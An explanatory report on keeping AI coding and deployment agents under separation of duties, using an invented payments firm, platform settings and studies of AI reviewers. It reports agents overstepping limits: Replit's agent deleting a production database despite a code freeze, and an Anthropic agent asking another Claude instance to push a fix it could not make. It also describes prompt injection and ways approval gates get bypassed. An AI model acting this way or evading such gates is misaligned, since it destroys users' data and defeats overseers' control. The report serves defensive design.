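| | Compliance agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling person | Lee | Priya |
| Acts | As itself | For Priya, with both names in the token |
| May read | Code, pull requests, test results, live policy rules, holds, audit trail, customer complaints | Approvals, test results and holds for the revision Priya chose |
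| May do | Comment on a pull request in a fixed form; place a hold | Start the release of that revision once |
| Duration | Standing permission, using tokens that last 15 minutes | A new grant for each release, which expires after 15 minutes if unused |
| Tools | Search, comment form, hold form | Status check, release request |
| May send data to | Pull requests and Lee | Release service and Priya |
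| Role ceiling excludes | Editing code or policy rules, approving, merging, deploying, overriding, lifting holds, changing permissions | Editing code, approving, merging, placing or lifting holds, overriding, reading the audit trail, opening servers or databases, changing permissions |

The compliance agent can't lift even its own holds, because a customer could plant an instruction to do so in a complaint. Lee can lift them after looking at the change. Comments follow a fixed form so that details from complaints and the audit trail stay out of the pull request.

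If Priya authorises routine patches in advance, her agent still gets a separate token for each one. The release service, not the agent, checks that the patch belongs to the class she authorised.

The deployment agent has no access to customer records, but once it releases the retention change, the nightly job will delete records using the job's own permissions. If the change is wrong, restricting the agent's access can't stop the job from deleting the wrong records, so the firm still depends on the gates that a change must pass before release.

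## Enforcing the separation in the deployment pipeline

A gate is software outside the model that checks a condition and blocks an action if the condition fails, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. The payments firm could instead copy its role table into the coding agent's instructions and tell it never to approve or release its own work. The agent would probably comply most of the time, but nothing would stop it if it misread that instruction or followed a conflicting one planted in the text it reads.

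### Why an instruction is not a gate

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that encounters planted instructions while fixing a bug. The agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. If the planted text misleads it, the agent can waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change goes no further than a draft pull request. OpenAI also warns that a second model reviewing the first can flag ambiguous actions, but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

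An incident in July 2025 involved an instruction that no technical control enforced. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a company that hosts and runs its customers' software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the production database anyway, and Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

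Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the agent and did not change its access to the database. With separate databases, an agent working in development could ignore the freeze and still not reach the production data.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how reliably three models enforce a prompt that requires explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each ruled on 150 proposed actions five times. Together they allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden action. The models' five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

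The first two percentages probably understate how well the instruction would work with a person on hand. Jing's headline figures count requests for approval as granted, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own requests. A model that obeyed the prompt by stopping to ask is therefore counted as a failure. Omar would presumably have refused some of those requests if he had been there to answer. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because an auditor could hardly rely on a control that decides the same case differently from one run to the next.

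Jing also cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to decide which actions an agent may take.

### The retention change at four gates

Dana's coding agent has corrected its pull request, which now cuts the general retention period to five years and keeps dispute evidence for six. Lee and Ruth have lifted their holds. The change still has to pass four gates, each of which somebody can reconfigure.

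| Gate | Condition for passing | Who could change the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected main branch | Passing tests and Omar's approval | Repository administrators |
| Required reviewers for sensitive files | Approval from the listed owner of each file | Anyone who can get a change to the list merged |
| Approval before release | Priya's decision to release | Repository administrators, and anyone who can change the release script |
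| Check of the deployed program | The program matches the one built from the approved revision | Anyone who controls the build or release service |

A **protected branch** accepts a change only through a pull request that meets the stated conditions. An agent with an administrator's login can change those conditions, which is how a script at Bashi AI could set the number of required approvals to zero. The payments firm therefore gives no agent administrator rights. It keeps the branch settings in a file, and a small service applies the file only after a security engineer has approved the edit and Priya has released it. GitHub calls a set of such conditions a ruleset and recommends alerts for any attempt by an agent to bypass one.

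**Required reviewers.** Code that deletes records may need approval from specific people rather than from any engineer. Teams using GitHub can name code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files, and require their approval for changes to those files. The payments firm makes Omar's team the owner of the retention settings. The list of owners is also a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too. Otherwise Dana's agent could propose removing the retention settings from the list, and one of Dana's teammates could approve the change.

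GitHub also recommends rulesets that require human review of every edit to the files that configure agents. These files include an agent's standing instructions, its skills (instructions for particular tasks) and the list of outside tools it can call. One edit can change how agents behave across many sessions and repositories, even though the files often look like harmless documentation. At the payments firm, a security engineer has to approve each edit, so the coding agent can propose new instructions for itself but can't put them into effect.

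**Approval before release.** Omar's approval lets the code merge. The release job then pauses until Priya approves the release. The script that defines the pause usually sits in the same repository as the code, so it belongs on the list of sensitive files. The firm should also withhold the production credential from the job until Priya approves, so that a job whose script lacks the pause cannot log in to production.

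**Check of the deployed program.** Omar read source code, but production runs a program that a build service makes from that code, often with libraries it downloads along the way. The build service can compute a hash of the finished program, a short string calculated from its bytes. In practice, changing any of the bytes changes the hash. The build service records which revision the program came from, and the release service installs only a program with a matching hash.

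This check depends on the build service, so neither Dana nor her agents should control that service. If Dana's agent could alter the build, the service might produce the wrong program from the right source and record a hash that matched that program. OpenAI advises firms to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and this gate is the closest of the four to the nightly job. It can stop the wrong program even if someone has misconfigured the branch rules.

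### How GitHub and GitLab treat agents

GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who assigned the task to Copilot. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the purpose is to have an independent review before merging. The rule matters only in repositories that require approvals, and it may not cover another supplier's agent that opens pull requests from its own account. The payments firm can test this by having Dana approve a harmless change from her agent and checking whether GitHub counts her approval.

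An AI review doesn't count as an approval by default either, but GitHub lets administrators change that. An enterprise can switch Copilot's approvals off everywhere or let its organisations decide. An organisation can switch them on or off for all its repositories, enable them for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators, who can also limit the file paths Copilot may approve. The payments firm could allow these approvals for its help pages only. It should set this at the organisation level, so an administrator on Dana's team can't extend it to the retention code.

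According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot doesn't review certain files, including some that list the outside libraries a program depends on. Its approval is therefore no evidence that anyone checked a new library, and new libraries were one of the dangers in OpenAI's example. Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. GitHub describes this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it is also a good reason to require a human approval whenever a pull request changes the instruction files. These details don't settle whether an AI reviewer is good enough to be the second approver at all.

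The two GitHub rules may leave a gap when Copilot reviews its own work. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that automatic reviews could cover pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later it added a setting that lets Copilot's approvals count. Neither the announcement of that setting nor the documentation excludes pull requests that Copilot wrote. Without an exclusion, Dana could ask Copilot for a change and Copilot could approve it, even though GitHub won't accept Dana's own approval. Microsoft says Copilot's pull requests require human approval before they merge, which would close the gap, but a firm should test this before turning the setting on.

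The setting also departs from GitHub's earlier position. Its *Code review in the age of AI* argued in 2025 that developers would always make the final decision to merge, and that nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it. Under the new setting, a person may still merge the code, but the approval required to do so can come from Copilot.

GitHub has another gate that applies before code review. Tests on GitHub run the code they check in workflows, which are automated jobs that may have access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot adds code to a pull request, workflows don't start by default until a person has looked at the change and approved the run. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) describes a setting that lets repository administrators remove this step so that tests don't have to wait for a person. GitHub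 warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository. The payments firm could reasonably remove the step where workflows have no access to secrets and can't write to anything important.

GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that combines the identities of an agent's service account and the person who started the task. The agent can access only what both can access. Scheduled tasks are an exception because they run without a human user.

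Recording who started a task doesn't by itself stop that person from approving the result. Miami University's *Best Practice* shows how a GitLab customer might write its approval rule. The university bars both the author of a merge request (GitLab's equivalent of a pull request) and anyone who has added code to it from approving it. If an agent writes the change under its service account, this wording excludes the service account but doesn't clearly exclude Dana. A GitLab customer should extend the rule to the person who started the task and test that the platform applies it.

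From version 18.2, GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* lets customers exempt chosen service accounts from approval policies, for work such as automatic version updates. An agent whose account is on the exemption list can skip the approval gate, so the list needs the same protection as the gate. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting GitLab's AI reviewer formally approve merge requests. Customers should check whether their version allows this and whether such an approval counts toward the required approvals.

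### A measured test of gates outside the model

Jing also built and tested a system in which software outside the model makes the decision. It has four roles, which correspond roughly to proposing, approving, deploying and inspecting records. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate checks the action against 17 fixed rules, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human, whose silence counts as refusal. An executor with the necessary privileges rechecks the approval and runs only what the gate has passed. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

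The planner can submit an action as ordinary command text or as a form with fixed fields for the operation, the files and any other details. With the form, the gate does not need to work out what command text would do.

Jing's 313 test cases consist of 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full arrangement. Five of the disguised attempts could not have run on any system, so the main results cover the other 117.

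| Variant | Disguised attempts let through, of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| All four roles, with a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The table leaves out three variants, including one that accepted only forms and so faced just 18 of the disguised attempts.

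The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It limits which files a running program can change, regardless of the gate's result. Jing points out that crediting the four roles with this improvement would overstate what they achieve. Gates therefore shouldn't be the payments firm's only protection. If the nightly job's account could delete only records older than the legal minimum, a bad change that got past every gate would do less harm.

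All six tasks were wrongly refused because the gate permitted work in some folders that the sandbox had closed. Jing recommends aligning the two, which might prevent many of these refusals. The modelled results originally showed 11 refusals, but five were errors because the model treated reading a file as changing it.

The models given only an instruction refused fewer legitimate tasks and stopped far fewer attacks. Judged by the majority of five answers, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30 legitimate tasks and let through 53 of 59 disguised attempts. The other two models carried out every legitimate task and let through 56 and 59 of the attempts. Jing tested the models on a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison is more reliable for the direction of the difference than for its size.

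The 7.7% also depends on which attacks the test includes. The full arrangement had a false-allow rate of 23%, apparently among the 74 openly dangerous operations. As with the models, this counts every request for human approval as granted, so an attentive person would probably have lowered both figures. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it refused to act in 87.5% of cases. A release gate needs to do better, since a change should never pass because a policy file is missing.

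Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of how the sandbox behaves instead of running every case. In a partial check on the real software, five of 66 usable attempts (7.6%) took effect. The model had predicted five successes among the 94 attempts in that check, but none of them was among the five that actually succeeded, so the similar totals may be partly luck. Jing found stronger evidence for the sandbox by comparing 88 attempts with it on and off. Of these, 45 went through only when it was off, and none went through only when it was on.

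Jing, an independent researcher, designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran everything on a single Windows computer. Jing assumed that an attacker can't alter the gate, its rules or the log, so the results provide no evidence about an agent that can edit its own gate. Jing also didn't test agents that collude, which is a serious omission because collusion is the main way left to defeat separation of duties once a firm has put it in place. The results are good evidence that enforcement outside the model can work much better than an instruction, but the 7.7% isn't an estimate of how often a company's release gates would fail.

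### Tying an approval to exact bytes

Suppose Omar approves a settings file that sets the retention period for dispute evidence to six years. The coding agent then tidies the file and accidentally changes the six to a five. An approval for "the retention fix" would still seem to cover the file. If the approval contains the file's hash, the executor can hash the file it is about to use, find that the two hashes differ and refuse to continue.

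Let h be the hash in the approval, b the bytes about to run and H the function that computes a hash. The executor should proceed only if

H(b) = h, and nobody has used the approval before.

Jing's first version checked only the hash of the request, which described the action, not the hash of the file that would run. In two of seven tests where a file was altered after approval, the altered file deleted a decoy file. After Jing corrected the check, none of the seven altered files ran. Across all 31 attacks on the approval process, adding a check of the file's bytes just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

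GitHub offers part of this protection by cancelling Copilot's approval when new code arrives. That ties the approval to a version of the source code, but not to the program the build service makes from it. The payments firm still needs the final gate to connect the approval to that program.

The hash also has to cover everything that determines what the program does. If the nightly job read the retention period from a database, someone could change the period there without altering the program, and the hash would still match. To prevent this, the firm would have to keep the period in the program or put changes to the database through the same gates.

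An approval should also work only once, because the same program can be safe to release one day and harmful another. Suppose the firm releases the change on Monday and reverses it on Wednesday after finding that it breaks customers' statements. The hash of Monday's program still matches the approval. If the approval remained valid, an agent that retried the release on Thursday could bring the fault back without asking anyone. With a single-use approval, Priya would have to decide again.

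Jing has the executor mark an approval as used, so that a failure in a later step can't leave it valid. In Jing's tests, an earlier version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the corrected version blocked all of them. The fault didn't show in the log because each reuse looked like an ordinary approved action. Jing found it and the system's three other defects by running tests, after design review had missed all four.

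### Keeping the writer from running the program

*L3M*, the design for agents that extend themselves, goes further than Jing's by separating writing a program from running it. A writer can edit the program but can't run it. A gate approves the exact bytes by their hash, and any later edit voids the approval. An executor can run the approved bytes but can't change them, and it can save results only in a fresh folder. This resembles Clark and Wilson's 1987 rule that people who create a program may not run it on live data.

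In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, which is a file of commands for building software, and only a human can approve it. The hash covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. After approval, an agent can run the Makefile without further review, but it can't add its own instructions to the run.

Larger builds can use two agents. A builder can write and compile the source code but has no permission to run the result. A runner receives the finished program, identified by its hash, and can't alter it. If a planted instruction misleads the builder into producing a harmful program, that program does nothing until someone hands it to the runner, and a misled runner can only run the program it was given.

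The design also restricts network access. The system first downloads the libraries it needs, in a stage that has no access to the private source code. Once a stage has had access to that code, neither it nor any later stage can use the network. If a library is missing, the build fails instead of reconnecting.

The separation between builder and runner has exceptions. Compiling can run parts of the code, so the build stage needs its own sandbox even if the builder can't run the finished program. Agents may also run small tools they have written for themselves, provided the tools pass automatic checks that limit them to the access the agent already has. The separation is optional, and a firm has to set it up.

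*L3M* supports its design with mathematical proofs, whereas Jing counts the attacks that get through. The proofs cover individual checks, such as the rule that no agent can grant itself permissions. They don't show that the whole system is safe or that an approved program does the right thing, and the gate would still let through a Makefile that a person approved without reading.

The builder and the runner also need different owners, as the coding and deployment agents at the payments firm do. If Dana controlled both, *L3M* would still protect the firm against a planted instruction that misled only one, but not against her mistakes or dishonesty.

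## Whether an AI reviewer can count as the second approver

The payments firm's gates can confirm that an approval names the right revision and comes from someone other than Dana, but they don't check how well the approver reviewed the change. Omar could approve a bad change after a glance, and an AI reviewer could approve one because it misreads the code the same way the coding agent did.

If Omar's team runs a review agent that Dana can't configure, the agent would pass the owner check, and SOC 2's wording would allow it to approve the change. Whether the firm should allow this depends on how independent the agent's judgement is and how carefully Omar would have read the change himself.

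### Three positions on human review

In 2025, before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count, it said that developers "will always own the merge button". It divided the work by the kind of judgement required. AI would handle typos, unused arguments and familiar security flaws. People would decide on architecture, teach junior colleagues and ask whether the company should build a feature. A person still had to merge every change, regardless of its risk.

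In May 2026, Mirage Security's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* appeared on Hacker News under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore". Mirage interprets SOC 2 as requiring, in practice, human review "or at least controls that prove no single person can unilaterally ship". On that reading, human approval is only one way to stop a developer from shipping alone. An AI reviewer can serve the same purpose only if the developer can't alter it or the rules that decide which changes skip human review.

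Anthropic also reserves human approval for riskier changes. Its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company sorts code into risk tiers based on where the code is. People review regulated or critical code, and some entire codebases strictly require human approval. Elsewhere, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow focus, examine a pull request. Anthropic logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people check a risk-weighted sample. Anthropic is less strict at the planning stage, where a team may approve its own project if Claude rates the launch as low risk.

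One team at OpenAI has agents review each other's work by default. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which the company's Codex agent wrote every line of code, about a million in five months. The team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review the pull requests but "aren't required to". Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they have no further objections. The agents often merge their own pull requests.

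Lopopolo describes no risk classes. The agent decides which tasks need judgement and calls a person only for those. The team relies on automated rules for code structure and on repairing mistakes after merging. When agents produce far more than people can read, Lopopolo argues, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He accepts that the same policy would be irresponsible on a project with less output, and warns against assuming that the results would carry over elsewhere without similar investment. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. At the payments firm, mistakes are easy to correct only until the nightly job runs at midnight.

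### Why companies are moving review to agents

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Clinton, who also says the team could move only as fast as people could review. Mirage says its code changes rose 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount, and that human review was the only problem left after it rebuilt everything else.

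*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the same bottleneck at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times.

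| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but silently approved roughly twice as many changes as before. Nearly all the extra work therefore went into silent approvals, which leave the least evidence of thought. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, so these figures can't show how many changes people approved without one.

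The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. That is mildly reassuring about AI review, but He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses many defects and any slow decline in code quality. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new codebases, so other firms may not see the same gains in output.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

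A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the author missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

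Changing supplier helped only modestly. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often in the smaller set and about 7 points more often in the larger one. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes, although each will make fewer of them.

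Kim and colleagues also used strong models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. An AI reviewer could likewise approve the retention change if it overlooked the disputes job, as the coding agent did.

Exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that a person would do better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison between models and people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The gap is large enough that differences in the questions probably don't explain all of it.

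Adding more models doesn't help if the firm decides by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A review gate can make better use of that than an exam can, because it can let any single reviewer block a change. This produces more false alarms, which somebody has to read.

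Clinton says Anthropic uses several narrow reviewers partly because they don't share biases and blind spots, but he gives no measurement of this. A reviewer told to look only for leaked passwords will probably find some that a general reviewer misses, but if both run on Claude, they may still misunderstand the same code.

Test results are more encouraging for code than for exam questions. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review their own programs and each other's. Reviewing its own work helped Codex but not Claude. The study's explanation is that Claude had already checked its work while writing, since it took 86.2 seconds per task and Codex took 38.5. If so, a second review helps most when the code was written hastily, even if the same model does both.

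The reviewers in that study could also edit the program, and they sometimes broke working code while tidying it. At the payments firm, a reviewer that edits a change becomes one of its authors and can no longer approve it.

### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also be biased towards approving its own code. Early evidence for this bias was weaker than it looked. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

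*Style, Not Self* (2026) compared models' preferences for their own code with other models' judgments of the same pairs of short Python programs. Claude Haiku preferred its own program to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. The gap of about 11 points disappeared once the study put all the code into a uniform style. DeepSeek usually preferred the other model's program to its own.

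The conversation in which a model gives its opinion seems to matter more. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models on coding and other tasks. A model rated a patch either in a new conversation or in the one where it had just written the patch. The study scored how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the old one, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

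The most worrying result concerned insecure patches that a model had written after reading planted instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if it reviewed the patch in the conversation where it had written it. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

A firm can easily fix this problem by running every review in a new session. OpenAI's team would benefit from doing so if Codex currently reviews its changes in the session that wrote them. The score of 0.99 also suggests that a model can recognise many of its own mistakes in a new session. However, the patches came from public software projects, and Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files. A reviewer in a new session would still not know about Ruth's promise to the merchant.

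### An agent that approved another agent's requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how approval between agents can go wrong in an ordinary business. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. After Claudius gave out too many discounts and free items in the first phase, the two companies added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required Claudius to get its approval for financial decisions.

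By some measures the control worked. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though the shop gave up all the revenue from a sale in both cases. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the chief executive.

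Anthropic attributes the failure partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

An approval rate of eight in nine doesn't by itself show that the reviewer was too lenient, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic didn't run the shop with a different model as chief executive, so it can't separate the effect of the shared model from that of poor instructions. The company found that fixed procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than the chief executive did.

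### How carefully people approve

People approve agents' requests even more readily than Cash did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high rate is expected. The Decoder reports that new users skip the requests entirely in about 20% of sessions by turning on full automatic approval, and that the share rises with experience.

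A better test is whether people stop the dangerous requests. Hyrax, a software vendor, describes an experiment by Anthropic in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used its data to justify replacing manual approval with this classifier as the default on several plans. The experiment also tested single commands, not code review. Jing's general-purpose models, given only an instruction, let most dangerous operations through, so not every AI reviewer performs as well as the classifier. Even so, a human approval step that stops only one in seven dangerous commands is hard to defend.

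People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A user reviewing a plan makes one decision about a whole piece of work, whereas permission requests can interrupt the user dozens of times in an afternoon.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-generated pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% received no review from people or AI agents. Of those that were reviewed, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%.

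The same study's counts suggest that people don't neglect AI-written code more than other code. In projects with both kinds of pull request, at least one person reviewed about 30% of those written by AI and about 31% of those written by people. But about 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A firm that counts any human comment as a review would therefore count an instruction such as "fix the failing test" as oversight.

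People who do review AI-written code may give it extra attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, although the checks they reported were much the same.

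*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less careful review in open-source projects. Most changes that people had written with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Together, the studies suggest that human reviewers can be careful with AI-written code, but many changes never get a careful human review.

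### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose the payments firm makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. If an approver misses a share m of the faulty changes, 50 × m of them get through.

| Approver | Share of faults missed | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Omar, reading every change carefully | 30% | 15 |
| AI reviewer that shares the coding agent's blind spots | 60% | 30 |
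| Omar, reading half the changes and approving the rest unread | 65% | 32.5 |
| AI reviewer first, then Omar reading every change carefully | 18% | 9 |

The AI reviewer lets through twice as many faults as an attentive Omar. But if he reads only half the changes, Omar catches slightly fewer faults than the AI reviewer. He would have to read at least 57% of them to do better. A firm that requires human approval but gives its reviewers twice the work may end up with less protection than it thinks.

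The figure in the last row holds only if Omar is as likely to spot the faults the AI reviewer missed as any others. If those are harder for him to find, or he checks less carefully because he sees that the AI has approved, more than nine faults will get through. Even so, the row shows why an AI review can be worth having when it doesn't count as the approval.

The 60% miss rate also has to come from a test on changes written by the coding agent or a similar one. An AI reviewer might miss 60% of the faults in the agent's work but only 30% of those in code written by people, so a supplier's benchmark based on human-written code could understate how many faults the reviewer will miss.

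### When an AI approval is defensible

An AI reviewer can reasonably count as the second approver for some changes if the firm meets six conditions. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

| Condition | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm lists the low-risk classes in advance | A missed fault that does lasting harm | Companies report good results, without a comparison group |
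| The reviewer has a different controlling person from the author | One person approving their own work through an agent | Long experience with human controls, but no experiment with AI reviewers |
| The reviewer runs on a different model | Shared blind spots | Mixed: models from different companies still share many errors |
| The change passes deterministic tests, which give the same result every time | An approval based only on a model's opinion | Good for fixed gates in general, weaker if the coding agent wrote the tests |
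| The firm can easily reverse the change | A fault that nobody notices until after release | A sound argument, but no direct measurement |
| People check a sample of the approvals | A reviewer that gets worse unnoticed | Anthropic does this but gives no figures on what the samples find |

Clinton reports that the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other improvements could have caused the fall, but there is no sign of a disaster in the figures. Omar's team could approve a class of low-risk changes in advance, as Priya can with routine patches. A named person would then be accountable for that class, since the AI reviewer can't be.

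**A different person must control the reviewing agent.** The owner check already requires this, but it isn't enough if agents can recruit each other. After a model upgrade at Anthropic, an agent that investigated faults but couldn't change code asked another Claude instance to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. If the only reviewer had been another Claude instance, it would have been less certain to catch it.

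The payments firm should use a different model for review if doing so costs little. If it can take only one precaution, it should run each review in a new session, because the evidence for that is stronger.

**Deterministic tests** are worth more if they come from somewhere other than the coding agent. Lee's examples of permitted and forbidden retention periods would catch a five-year limit on dispute evidence even if every model at the firm had missed it. Anthropic similarly requires its reviewers to write a proof that each fault they report is real. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the rest would need to be caught some other way.

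Lopopolo's policy of merging first and correcting later depends on changes being easy to reverse, and He and colleagues' steady reversal rate is reassuring only under the same condition. A firm should ask whether it can undo the effects of a change as well as the change itself.

Having a person check a small random sample of an AI reviewer's approvals is a weak test of the reviewer. In the invented example, the AI reviewer approves 980 changes, of which 30 are faulty. If Omar carefully reads 100 of them, he can expect to find about two faults. If the reviewer missed only 30% of faulty changes, he would find about one, so he could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. Planting known faults would show the difference much sooner, and Anthropic's staff try to slip malicious changes past new reviewers. Until a new reviewer has earned trust, it only posts comments and a person approves the changes.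 Samples are short, though, so the people reading them are less likely to be tired from dozens of approvals that day.

At the payments firm, a wording correction on a help page could meet all six conditions, and the review agent run by Omar's team could approve it. A layout change to customers' statements might qualify later, once the agent has done well on planted faults. The retention change doesn't qualify, because the firm can't easily reverse the deletions. Omar has to approve that change himself, and he can use the agent's findings to decide where to look first.

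## Stopping, overriding and making emergency changes

Omar can read the retention change carefully and still miss something, so other people need a way to stop it. The payments firm lets many people place a hold but very few move a change forward, because a mistaken hold usually only delays the change, while a mistaken release can permanently destroy records.

Suppose six people look at a faulty change and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing the fault. If any one of them can place a hold, the chance of stopping the change is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If any one of them could release the change alone, the firm would depend on the least careful of the six. Needless holds also add up. If each person wrongly objects to 2% of sound changes, again independently, the firm will hold about 11% of them, which is tolerable for changes that delete data but a nuisance for help pages.

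Under the role table, Dana can't hold a change she wrote, but she can withdraw it. She can hold Omar's changes when she reviews them.

### Stops that do harm

A hold leaves the live system as it is, which helps only if the live system is safe. If attackers are already using a security flaw, a hold on the fix leaves customers exposed. Stopping a running service can be worse. If someone halts a payments service, some customers may have paid without the merchants receiving the money. If factory staff switch off a gas alarm because of a software fault, it won't warn anyone of a leak.

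The payments firm therefore limits some stops. A hold on an urgent security fix lapses after an hour unless the director confirms it, and the fix still needs its usual approval after the hold lapses. Only the operator on call can halt the payments service, using a tested procedure that refuses new payments and completes those already under way. No agent can halt it, because someone could then shut down the business by planting an instruction in text the agent reads. Pausing the nightly deletion job for a day or two does little harm, so anyone on the on-call rota may do that alone.

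EU law requires a similar control in automated trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact the people who control it.

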